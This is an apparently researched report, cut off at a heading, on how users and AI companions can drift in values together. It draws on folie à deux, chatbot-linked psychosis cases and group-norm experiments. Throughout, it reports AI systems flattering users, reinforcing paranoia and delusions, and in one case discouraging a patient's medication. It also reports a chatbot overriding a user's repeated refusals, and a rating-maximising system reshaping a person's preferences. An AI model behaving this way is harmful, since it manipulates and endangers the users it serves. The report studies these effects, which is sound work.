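# Measuring gradual value drift between users and AI companions

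## What joint value drift is and what it takes to show it

Value drift between a person and an AI companion is a gradual change in what one or both of them treat as acceptable, in steps that are each too small to notice. An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a continuing friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it as one. Some people talk to one for months. Over that time, the person adapts to the chatbot, its replies adapt to the person, and they may end up following rules that neither would have accepted at the start.

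In an invented example, Tess starts talking to a companion she names Otto in January. Her sister criticises the way she is raising her son, and Tess regards critical relatives as a nuisance to put up with. Otto's early replies suggest a calm talk with the sister. In March Tess skips a family lunch after a sharp text message, and Otto replies that she has a right to some peace. By May she has muted her sister, and Otto calls this a healthy boundary. She starts to complain about an aunt, then about her father. By September both of them treat a single critical remark as enough reason to cut a relative off for good, though Tess cannot name an evening when anything changed. In January she would have called cutting someone off for one remark cruel, and Otto would have advised against it if asked with no other context.

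### How a companion adapts, and the tools for studying it

A companion runs on a large language model, a program that replies to text with text. Its context window is the part of the conversation the model can use when it writes a reply. With stored memory, the app also saves notes or excerpts from old conversations and adds them to new ones, so what a user typed in March can shape a reply in September. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) lists persistent memory, named personas and training that rewards continued engagement among the features providers use to cultivate trust and reliance.

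Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good reason. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe it as a by-product of training models to maximise users' approval. They also argue that in a long relationship with an AI, the user's feedback shapes the system, while the system shapes what the user wants and how the user judges what they get.

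Studies in this field often use randomised trials and LLM judges. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers gave them. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or labels messages in place of a human. It can process far more conversations than people could read, but it makes its own errors.

### Values, and the things that resemble them

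A value is a lasting principle by which someone judges what is good or acceptable. A norm is a narrower, shared standard of what may be said, asked or done, and in this report it applies within one user-companion pair. For example, Tess and Otto reached the norm that one critical remark justifies ending contact, and this norm reflects a change in how much weight Tess gives to family loyalty.

Other things about Tess could change over the same months. She might come to believe that her sister has been lying about her, which is a belief about facts. She might feel uneasy on days when she cannot log in, which is attachment, or feel less lonely, which is wellbeing. Any of these can change while her values stay the same. A person can grow very fond of a companion and still think it wrong to drop a sister over one remark. Someone's standards may also shift a long way while they feel perfectly well.

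Researchers measure values and dependence with different questionnaires. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available questionnaires into families. Value scales cover moral, political and ideological outlook, and include Schwartz's widely used inventory of basic human values. Psychosocial scales cover loneliness, attachment and dependence, and wellbeing scales cover satisfaction and a sense of purpose. The paper also describes five controlled studies of chatbot use lasting between three and twelve weeks. The outcomes it names for them are loneliness and socialising, perceptions of the chatbot as humanlike, intimacy and self-disclosure, psychological dependence, and users' perceptions of their relationships. It lists no value scale among these outcomes, so they don't support inferring a change in values from a rise in dependence.

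Mitchell and colleagues include "value & goal drift" in their list of long-term effects and describe it as "observable only over developmental time". They cite only work by Kirk and co-authors as evidence for it. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the drift of preferences and identity under AI influence had received "surprisingly little empirical attention".

### Joint drift and ordinary convergence

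When two people talk a lot, their values often become more similar. If one starts at 20 on some scale and the other at 30, and they settle on 28, they have converged, which needs no special explanation. In joint drift, both parties move outside the range between their starting positions.

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no study. Let a scale from 0 to 100 record how acceptable it is to cut off a critical relative. The user starts at 30. The companion starts at 20, meaning that its replies to a standard question support that view. In each session the companion moves halfway towards the user and then adds a push of 3 points, because its replies go a little further than the user did. The user then moves a quarter of the way towards the companion's new position. With *u* for the user, *c* for the companion and *b* for the push:

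*c*(new) = *c* + ½(*u* − *c*) + *b*

*u*(new) = *u* + ¼(*c*(new) − *u*)

| After session | User, no push | Companion, no push | User, push of 3 | Companion, push of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 28.8 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 26.9 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 39.3 | 42.9 |
| 20 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 51.3 | 54.9 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 75.3 | 78.9 |

Without the push, the weighted average 0.8*u* + 0.2*c* stays at its starting value of 28, and both parties settle there. With the push, the average rises by 0.4*b* every session, which is 1.2 points when *b* is 3, and the companion soon stays 3.6 points above the user. After 40 sessions, the user is near 75 and the companion near 79. The rule is linear and would exceed the top of the scale before session 60, so a real process would have to level off somewhere.

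As the example shows, a real study could miss the drift by ending too early. After one session, the user has moved down slightly, towards the companion, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the companion had a moderating effect. At two sessions a week, a four-week study would end with the user near 37, a modest rise that questionnaire noise could easily hide. The climb also depends on both parties continuing to move. If the user stayed at 30, the companion would settle at 36. If the companion stayed at 20, the user would fall to 20, which is ordinary persuasion rather than joint drift.

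The definition depends on where the pair ends up relative to its starting range, regardless of how far either member moves. If the companion had started at 90 and both had ended at 75, the user would have moved just as far as in the table. That would be value drift in the user, possibly a serious case, but the pair would still be within its starting range.

Models of opinion change show why the push matters. *Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Susceptibility* (2017) makes the common assumption that each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the current ones. Under that rule, the highest opinion in a group can never rise and the lowest can never fall, so the group stays within its starting range. *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation* (2019) uses the word "extremization" for a group becoming more extreme than it began, and notes that most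 of the models it reviews cannot produce this. Those that can typically assume hostility between members that grows with their disagreement. Tess and Otto are not hostile to each other, but a small, steady excess in one party's replies is enough to carry them past their starting range. Sycophancy is a plausible source of that excess, since a flattering reply may endorse a little more than the user proposed. We would need to measure real companions' replies to know whether they contain such an excess and how large it is.

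### Three comparisons

Suppose Tess's score on the 100-point scale has gone from 30 to 75. To call this drift between her and Otto, a researcher needs to compare her with her past self and with other people, and ask what she and Otto, as they were at the start, would have thought of the resulting norm.

To compare her views with her own past views, someone must have asked her the same question before she began, or at least early on. Asking her in September what she thought in January is a poor substitute, because people's current views tend to affect how they remember their old ones. The dates matter as well as the answers. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but it may point to a worsening condition if it happens across ten weekly sessions, though the amount of text is about the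 same.

Showing that Tess has changed does not show that Otto caused the change. She may have changed because her sister became crueller, for example. The *value change* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, lists schooling, social practices, group conformity, personal experiences and shocks such as pandemics among the things that alter people's values.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem as a question: influence "relative to what?" Their answer is the path the person would have taken had the system done nothing. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, and they follow it from step to step. A system has influenced the person if

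P(θ₀, θ₁, … | system acts) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | system does nothing)

that is, if the spread of paths the person might follow differs between the two cases.

Nobody can observe Tess's life without Otto, so in practice researchers compare her with a group of similar people, preferably assigned at random. If people like her with no companion also rose by 35 points over those months, only about 10 of her 45 points could be attributed to Otto. A comparison with people who have no companion measures the effect of having one, while a comparison with people who have a different companion, say one that flatters less, measures the effect of that particular feature. The second kind of study can find no difference even if both companions shift their users a lot. Mitchell and colleagues add the usual weaknesses of long trials: participants drop out, they behave differently when they know that researchers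 log their chats, and most trials last weeks when the process may take months.

The remaining test is the starting-point test, which is whether the user and the companion, as they were at the beginning, would have accepted the norm the pair now follows. A norm can lie outside the starting range and still pass. Someone who started at 30 might have readily accepted a norm at 40 but refused one at 75. Since a researcher can't know at the outset where the pair will end up, they have to collect judgments on a wide spread of cases then and look up the relevant one later.

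The test seems easier for the companion, because one can put the question to the original model with an empty memory, provided that model still exists. Lange points out that a companion is usually a composite of one or more models, instructions, safety filters and memory systems, any of which the provider can change while the conversation formally continues. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexual roleplay from its app Replika, and users came back to companions they described as cold and distant. In April 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o markedly more flattering overnight and withdrew the update within days. Such a jump moves the companion's line on the graph, though neither party to the conversation caused it. An analyst who does not know the date of the update could easily mistake the jump for drift, or for persona drift, a model's own gradual departure from its given character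 over a long conversation.

A short study can cover part of what it takes to show joint value drift. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later.

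For acts where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. For acts where it argued for strictness, which involved only 26 of the returning participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The control ratings went from 5.58 to 5.38, a difference consistent with chance.

This is much closer to a measure of values than a loneliness score is, and it has both a baseline and a control. However, extreme first answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle too, so some of the shift could have happened without it. Control ratings that average near the midpoint would not reveal that tendency, but Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out. Participants judged particular acts, and their views on how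 severely to punish the same acts shifted much less consistently, so it is uncertain how deep the change went. The main limit is that the chats were brief and the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The experiment shows that a chatbot with a fixed aim can move a person's moral judgments for at least two weeks, but in the terms of the worked example, only the user's line could move.

### Drift and growth

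Even if a study showed that Tess's values had changed, that Otto was responsible, and that the January pair would have refused the September norm, it would not follow that anything had gone wrong. Tess's family may have been wearing her down for years. Her old rule of putting up with relatives may have kept her in that situation, and September Tess may be right to drop it. People change their values through friendship, reading, therapy and parenthood, and many are glad of it afterwards. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) says that drift is "not inherently harmful" and can support learning and constructive reflection. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, goes further, arguing that AI systems should avoid blocking legitimate value change as well as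 avoid causing illegitimate change.

A companion that always held Tess to her January views could discourage her from changing them. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in and describe it for a system that serves only the preferences a person had at the start. In their example, a therapy chatbot's user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot keeps encouraging them even if the user would have come to question them later.

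If we instead ask September Tess whether she endorses the change, she will answer by the standards the change gave her. Carroll and colleagues use a toy case to show what follows if a system serves whatever the person ends up wanting. Bob dislikes conspiracy material and rates his first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans more than two steps ahead, will always convert him. A system that counts only the final Bob's judgment has even less reason to hold back, because it ignores his early objection. Bob sincerely approves of the exposure at the end, but he does so because it changed him.

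Reflection has a similar weakness when the companion takes part in it. If Tess asks Otto whether she has been too hard on her father, a sycophantic reply adds agreement but no reason. Talking it over with someone who knew her in January and has no tendency to agree with her would count for more.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's selves an AI system should serve, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. One of their own proposals is to allow influence only if every earlier and later version of the person prefers the outcome to having had no system. Tess's case would pass if Tess in January and Tess in September both thought her better off with Otto than without. Few contested changes would pass this test, and in some of their examples the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

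Another approach is to examine how a change happened. For Tess, that means checking whether she chose to rethink her family ties, encountered the case against cutting people off, and could have stopped along the way. Kirk and colleagues frame this as autonomy, the ability to make choices that are authentically one's own, and concede that legitimate preference change is still hard to tell from undue influence in practice. Still, the two sides of the argument have the most in common here. Someone who thinks Tess has grown and someone who thinks Otto has worn down her judgment can agree that it matters whether she saw the change happening. A failed starting-point test is a good reason to examine how the change happened, but it is not enough on its own to call the change harmful.

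### Two conceptual frameworks from 2026

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the way a person and an adaptive AI system influence each other over repeated interactions. They say this leads to "cognitive and behavioral drift", a gradual and often unnoticed shift from a baseline towards a state the person would not typically reach alone. Cognitive drift covers beliefs, interpretive frames and how much evidence the person wants before feeling sure. Behavioral drift covers what the person then does, such as checking less, delegating more, or passing on political claims without verifying them.

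Under the proposed mechanism, inquiry narrows as the user asks questions that fit what they already think and the system tailors its answers to them. The user's confidence then rises without any new information. Even accurate answers can have this effect, by making a person feel better informed than they are. The effect may also spread to people who don't use chatbots, for example when one family member's AI-boosted certainty lowers the whole household's standard of proof. The definition includes two of the three comparisons, a baseline and a state the person would not have reached alone. However, it centres on beliefs and confidence, so values would need separate treatment.

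*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) examines drift in the AI system. Yao defines "alignment drift" as a process in which a system's replies depend less and less on the user's current message and more on the conversation history, while still seeming helpful. Yao distinguishes what a message literally states from what the system infers about the user. Each reply contains such inferences and stays in the context, so later inferences build on earlier ones. The user's approval reinforces the inferences that please them.

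Yao's main example is an exhausted office worker who tells a chatbot several times that they will not write a report that night. The chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it, and finally cites the worker's continued replies as evidence that they want to finish. Yao says that correction stops working at this stage and may strengthen the pattern. Yao also holds that drift can slow down but cannot reverse unless the user ends the conversation or clears the context. This assumes that the model can still read old replies, which may not be true once the context window is full.

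Neither paper contains measurements of its own. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer conjectures and a research agenda that calls for repeated-interaction experiments treating the person and the AI together as the unit of study. Yao describes the alignment-drift account as qualitative, based on direct observation, and untested in controlled experiments. The two papers fit together reasonably well, because one describes how the user's line in the worked example might move and the other describes how the companion's might. Neither estimates the size of the push or how far a real user follows it.

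## Folie à deux: shared delusion in human pairs and its extension to chatbots

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness for two", is a psychiatric condition in which two people in close contact share a delusion, a fixed belief that does not give way to contrary evidence. At least one of them would probably not have come to believe it alone. The condition is a useful comparison for value drift because clinicians have spent almost 150 years asking who influenced whom in such pairs, and what happens when they are separated. It is not itself value drift, since delusions are mostly beliefs about facts.

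### The syndrome and its subtypes

The French physicians Lasègue and Falret introduced the term folie à deux in 1877. *Folie a Deux* (Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021) summarises the three conditions Lasègue and Falret set. A more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one. The two live closely together without outside influence. The delusion is also somewhat plausible because it draws on common experience, hopes and anxieties. A belief that someone has bugged the room meets this last condition better than a belief that strangers can hear one's thoughts.

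*Folie à deux* (Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) describes a typical pair from Kozhikode in India. A 40-year-old woman believed that her neighbours were poisoning her drinking water and using black magic against her. She cut off contact with them and made her son stay indoors. She had been ill for eight years when the two reached hospital. Her son, by then 20, had come to hold similar beliefs about four years into her illness.

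In 1942 the psychiatrist Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and distinguished four subtypes.

| Subtype | How the second person comes to the delusion | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed | Accepts it from the first person without resistance | Gives it up |
| Communicated | Accepts it from the first person after much resistance | Keeps it |
| Induced | Already has other delusions and adds the first person's | Not specified |
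| Simultaneous | Develops it at the same time as the first person, usually after a trigger | Not specified |

In the imposed, communicated and induced subtypes, influence runs one way, from the person who has the delusion to the one who does not yet have it. In the simultaneous subtype, neither person is the source of the delusion. They may later strengthen each other's belief, but the definition does not require this.

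Most of Gralnick's scheme therefore does not describe joint drift. Suppose a 0 to 100 scale records how firmly each person believes in the neighbours' plot. In an imposed delusion, the mother might stay at 90 while her son climbs from 10 to 90. He has moved 80 points, but the pair has ended within its starting range. Joint drift would require the mother to move too, to a stronger or more elaborate conviction than she started with.

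Some case reports suggest that the person who first held the delusion is also influenced by the other. Schopfer and Eshmawey (2022), in *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, describe a mother and daughter in Geneva who lived in near-total seclusion for ten years and believed that everyone around them meant them harm. The doctors identified the mother as the source because she had authority over her daughter and directed her answers. Yet when the daughter visited her mother's ward, she reinforced the mother's delusions, and staff had to limit the visits. Bhutani and Huremovic could not identify a source in their case, which also involved a mother and daughter. The two women alternated during a single interview in who was dominant and who led in describing the danger. A clinician who names one partner as the source after one meeting may fail to record influence in the other direction.

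### What the published cases show

Later writers often cite the figures in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (2006). Arnone, Patel and Tan searched medical databases for cases published in any language between the end of 1993 and 2005, and followed up references by hand. They found 64 cases and kept 42, excluding those with more than one secondary partner. They compared the 42 with 61 cases from 1942 to 1993 that Silveira and Seeman had collected in *Shared psychotic disorder* (1995).

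Of the 42 newer pairs, 22 were married or cohabiting couples, 11 were siblings, eight were parent and child, and one was two friends. Both partners' delusions had the same content, and in 98% of cases the same intensity.

Arnone and colleagues report social isolation in 27 of the 42 pairs, or 64%. Their table lists 53 of the 61 older pairs as isolated and gives the percentage as 84%, but the correct figure is 87%. Silveira and Seeman's own summary gives 67.3%, which matches neither percentage. The safest reading is that about two-thirds of the pairs in each period were isolated.

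The reported durations are also odd. For the newer pairs, the average "duration of the association" is 31 months and the average "duration of the exposure" to the first person's psychosis is 73 months. Nobody can be exposed to a partner's illness for longer than they have known the partner. The longest association listed for these pairs is 81 months, too short for adult siblings. The two labels may have been swapped. Either way, the typical pair had been together for years before a doctor described them, far longer than most chatbot trials last.

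In the original description, the second person is mentally healthy apart from the borrowed delusion, which was true of 30 of the 42. Of the other 12, six also had schizophrenia, three depression, two bipolar disorder and one cognitive impairment. Arnone and colleagues suggest that some second partners would have become ill anyway, and that living with the first partner only affected when. Shared genes make this hard to rule out in siblings and in parents and children, but are a much weaker explanation for the married couples, who made up half of the sample.

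The review reports how often doctors separated the partners but gives no figures for how well separation worked. Eight second partners were separated from the first without medication, and 13 had both separation and medication. Arnone and colleagues conclude, mainly from how often doctors also prescribed drugs, that separation is often insufficient. Those prescriptions show what doctors thought necessary, but not what would have happened without the drugs.

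Kumar and colleagues put the Kozhikode mother and son in separate wards and gave the son no drugs for nearly a week, to see whether his delusion would fade. He got worse, though a week is a short trial for a belief he had held for four years. They then medicated him, and he recovered fully within a month. *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (2019) covers 48 children in 30 families. Doctors initially separated 18 of 45 children from the adults involved, and these children's symptoms turned out no differently from the others'. But the doctors didn't choose them at random and may have separated those in the worst situations.

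All these figures come from pairs in which a delusion spread. Kumar and colleagues point out that many people with schizophrenia live closely with relatives who never share their delusions. To learn whether isolation raises the risk, a researcher would need to know how many of those households are also isolated. Among Arnone and colleagues' pairs, the odds of isolation were 27 to 15, or 1.8. If, hypothetically, 20% of the unaffected households were isolated, their odds would be 0.25, about a seventh as high. If 60% were isolated, their odds would be 1.5, and isolation would barely distinguish the two groups. The reviews don't report the actual percentage.

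The published cases are also a selected group. Schopfer and Eshmawey write that the literature is almost entirely case reports, and that a psychiatrist may treat one partner without learning that someone else shares the delusion. A second partner who moves out and drops the belief is unlikely to appear in a journal. Textbooks describe isolation as part of the condition, so doctors may recognise it more readily in isolated pairs, which would inflate the figure.

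### The feedback loop proposed for chatbots

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that a person and a chatbot can get into a state similar to shared delusion between two people. They call the process "bidirectional belief amplification", a feedback loop in which each party's messages push the other further in the same direction.

The process begins in training, when developers ask people to rate sample replies and then adjust the model towards the replies that score well. Like other people, raters prefer information that supports what they already think (confirmation bias) and reasoning that leads to comforting conclusions (motivated reasoning). A model trained on their ratings can learn to validate people because validation feels good at the time, whether or not it helps them later.

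Suppose a user tells the chatbot that colleagues left them out of lunch, and that it felt intentional. The reply depends on this message, the conversation so far and any stored notes. Sycophancy makes the chatbot likely to agree. Dohnány and colleagues also point to role-play, their term for a model's ability to take on whatever character or style fits the context, which means a suspicious conversation tends to draw suspicious replies.

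The user then reads a fluent, confident answer and takes it as an outside opinion, although much of it comes from what they typed. Confirmation bias gives the answer extra weight, and anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things, may do the same. The chatbot's humanlike design encourages this tendency. The user is now surer that the colleagues meant harm and writes a more suspicious message, which becomes part of the context and affects the next reply.

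Dohnány and colleagues also describe a slower process that works through the user's social life. Someone with social anxiety may come to prefer a chatbot to people because it carries no risk of rejection and has no needs of its own to negotiate. That person then has fewer chances to check a belief against someone else's view.

To test the idea, they ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, all opening with the missed lunch. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, another played the chatbot with one of six personas ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, and a third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Higher paranoia in a chatbot message predicted higher paranoia in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia likewise predicted the chatbot's (0.450). Both relationships held after the analysis controlled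 for each party's own earlier level, which is the core of a statistical test for two-way influence.

The simulation shows that the loop can run in text. As Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, it provides little evidence about people, because a language model played the user. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result can't show how often an ordinary companion would do so. The same model wrote both sides of the dialogue and rated them, so any quirk in how it expresses suspicion would affect both the dialogue and the ratings.

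They call many aspects of the proposal speculative, including how common the loop is. The part about attachment has little direct support so far. They cite one study in which users' belief in a chatbot's intelligence predicted changes of mind on general-knowledge questions better than their belief in its consciousness did. If that result holds more widely, a user could be drawn in by a chatbot they regard as a clever tool rather than a friend.

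### How well the analogy fits

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, accept the comparison with folie à deux as a metaphor but reject it as a diagnosis. In the classic syndrome, a dominant partner passes on an existing delusion, but a chatbot has none to pass on because it holds no beliefs of its own. They think the comparison does capture how far ideas can drift when no other person is there to object. Dohnány and colleagues similarly concede that they use a chatbot's "belief" to mean its capacity to play a character who has one.

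The Kozhikode mother believed in the poisoning whether she was talking to her son, her brother or a doctor, whereas a chatbot's apparent conviction depends on the text it is given. In a new conversation with no stored memory, the same model may give a sober answer to a question it answered wildly an hour before.

The timing also differs. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, which found that the model adapted its language strongly to the user's first message, while users converged on the model's wording gradually. This finding concerns style, and convictions may not follow the same pattern. If they did, the companion's would shift sharply in the first few minutes and the user's slowly over weeks. A researcher who took the companion's baseline after the first session would then miss much of its change.

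A chatbot can also amplify an idea without being its source. Augustin and colleagues use a typology by Flathers and co-authors that distinguishes between a chatbot as an amplifier, which worsens existing symptoms, and as a catalyst, which sets off symptoms in someone with no history of them. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), one of the typology's creators says the catalyst role "certainly could happen" but is very hard to prove, especially from media reports.

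When the chatbot acts as an amplifier, the user is closer to Lasègue and Falret's dominant partner and the chatbot to the receptive one. The chatbot is an unusual receptive partner because it can discuss the subject indefinitely and its agreement sounds like expert opinion. The original account predicts that separation will help the receptive partner recover, but not necessarily the dominant one. So if the idea began with the user, taking the chatbot away might stop the idea from growing without making it disappear.

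### Whether technology causes delusions or only colours them

A rival view holds that the chatbot contributes little to the delusion beyond its subject matter. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their day, including radio, television and satellites. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes recent patients who felt that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts. Few would conclude that radio caused a patient's psychosis because the patient heard messages in it. Heavy chatbot use might also be an effect of the illness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* calls it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes their condition worse.

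Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, give the arguments on both sides, using a case of their own. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could communicate with him.

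She recovered on antipsychotic medication. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped it and restarted her prescription stimulant, and she went back to the chatbot, which by then ran on GPT-5. Three months later, after she lost sleep while traveling, the delusion about her brother returned, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues say that if chatbots merely encourage delusions that already exist, their role may be "more coincidental than causal", and they take the relapse as support for this. But they conclude from the logs before Ms. A's first admission that the chatbot clearly helped her first delusion to form. Unlike a television that a viewer suspects of sending messages, it replied to her idea and supplied material for it. Because Ms. A was also taking a stimulant, short of sleep and, by her own account, prone to magical thinking, the case can't establish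 that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues likewise say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

Chat logs are one kind of evidence that could separate the two views, since they can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced each element of a delusion, and when. They need to be read alongside an independent record of the person's health. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months, including chatbot replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages began before the crisis, but she had also had a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia before it, and doctors found a low fever when they examined her.

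Population figures would help show whether chatbots cause delusions or only shape their content. If they only shape content, delusions about chatbots should replace older themes while the number of first psychotic episodes stays the same. First episodes should become more common among heavy users than among similar light users if chatbots also cause delusions, after allowing for drugs, sleep and earlier illness. OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, but any population of 800 million would include many people with psychosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used health records from a large academic medical centre to estimate how common the condition is. They noted that earlier work consisted mainly of case reports, viewpoints and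 simulations. A count from one hospital still needs a comparison with patients who used chatbots lightly.

Sudden changes to a model, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, offer another way to separate the chatbot's effect from its users' vulnerability, because the users do not change overnight. If delusional conversations rose within days of the update and fell when the company withdrew it, the pattern would be hard to explain by vulnerability alone. It would still not show how many of those users became ill and how many only talked more freely about ideas they already had.

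### Isolation and separation as measurements

Isolation is worth recording as a risk marker in a study of value drift. A researcher following Tess, the invented user from the opening example, could ask her every month how many people she talks to about her family and how often any of them disagrees with her. The dates would matter because isolation can result from drift as well as be a condition for it. Each time Tess applies her new norm, she loses someone who might have argued against it. Isolation may have contributed to the change if her circle shrank before her ratings moved, but her standards may have changed first if it shrank afterwards.

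Separating a person from a chatbot can help show whether it sustained their delusion, but only if little else changes at the same time. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. His hospital care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and his grandiose ideas faded over two weeks, but during that time he also took the antipsychotic, began to sleep again and was away from recreational drugs. Shah and Morrin consider those drugs the likelier cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

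A cleaner version would ask a randomly chosen group of healthy companion users to pause for some weeks, and would ask everyone in the study the same fixed questions, called probes, before and after. If Tess's rating fell from 75 back towards 30 during the pause, and the ratings of people who kept using their companions did not fall, Otto was probably helping to keep hers high. If her rating stayed at 75, Otto may never have changed it, or he may have changed it and she now holds the view without him, as the second person does in Gralnick's communicated subtype. A pause also takes away company, which could affect her mood and therefore her answers. Giving some users a companion with no memory of them would help to separate the effect of losing company from the effect of losing that particular shared history.

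A researcher can give Otto, the companion, the same probe with and without the nine months of stored conversation, as many times as needed. The difference between the two sets of answers measures what the history adds. No psychiatrist could do this with the Kozhikode mother, because she could not be examined without the effects of her eight years of illness.

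## Group polarization: how discussion among like-minded people makes views more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of people who lean the same way to lean further that way after talking to each other. It resembles value drift more than folie à deux does, because it happens to healthy people and affects attitudes about what is right as well as beliefs about facts. It can also appear after a single discussion, so psychologists can study it in controlled experiments. In older experiments that showed ordinary convergence, people who made judgments together became more alike without becoming more extreme.

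### Shared norms in a dark room

A small, fixed light in a completely dark room seems to move, because the viewer has nothing to compare its position with. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), the psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion to study how people form a standard when they have no objective one. He first asked 19 people, one at a time, to estimate how far the light moved on each of 100 trials. Each person's estimates clustered around a typical distance, but the median ranged from 0.36 to 9.62 inches across people.

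Sherif then had people call out their estimates together, in eight pairs and eight groups of three. In half of these groups, each person had one session alone before the three sessions together. For the four pairs that began alone, the gap between the partners' median estimates, in inches, was as follows.

| Pair | Alone | Together, first session | Together, second session | Together, third session |
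|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.12 | 1.03 | 2.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 6.81 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 5.59 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The other four pairs had three sessions together and then one alone, on a different day. Partners agreed almost at once and were still only 0.18 to 0.73 inches apart when they judged alone. Seven of the eight people stayed within 0.4 inches of their own median from the last joint session. Each pair's judgments also stayed at roughly the same level throughout, so the partners converged without drifting together.

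Hood and Sherif (1962), in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus*, cite studies in which people kept to such norms after 28 days and after a year. Norms can still fade when newcomers replace the people who hold them. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes an army custom of addressing officers in the third person. After a year of war had filled the ranks with civilians, only a few old-timers kept it up. No newcomers join a user and their AI companion, but a model update may replace the companion overnight.

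Only about a quarter of Sherif's participants thought the others had influenced them. Hood and Sherif found a similar lack of awareness in 24 male students. Each student sat in the dark while an unseen "observer", who was working for the experimenters, called out 18 distance estimates. Students who overheard estimates of 1 to 5 inches later gave a median estimate of 3.98 inches when judging alone, while those who overheard 6 to 10 inches gave 6.79. Yet 22 of the 24 said the observer had got the distances wrong. Someone using an AI companion might likewise disagree with it and sincerely deny any influence, yet still have moved towards its views.

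In another experiment, described in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif paired each of seven people with a partner who secretly kept every estimate within an inch of a set figure. Each participant then made estimates alone in a second session. In six of the seven pairs, more of the participant's 50 estimates fell within the partner's range in this session than when the partner was present. One participant recalled resenting the partner's near-identical answers and thought this had pushed their own answers away from the partner's on the first day. Sherif suggests that people may resist an acquaintance's suggestion face to face and accept it after leaving. A researcher who questions users only during or right after a chat could therefore underestimate the companion's influence.

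### From averaging to extremity

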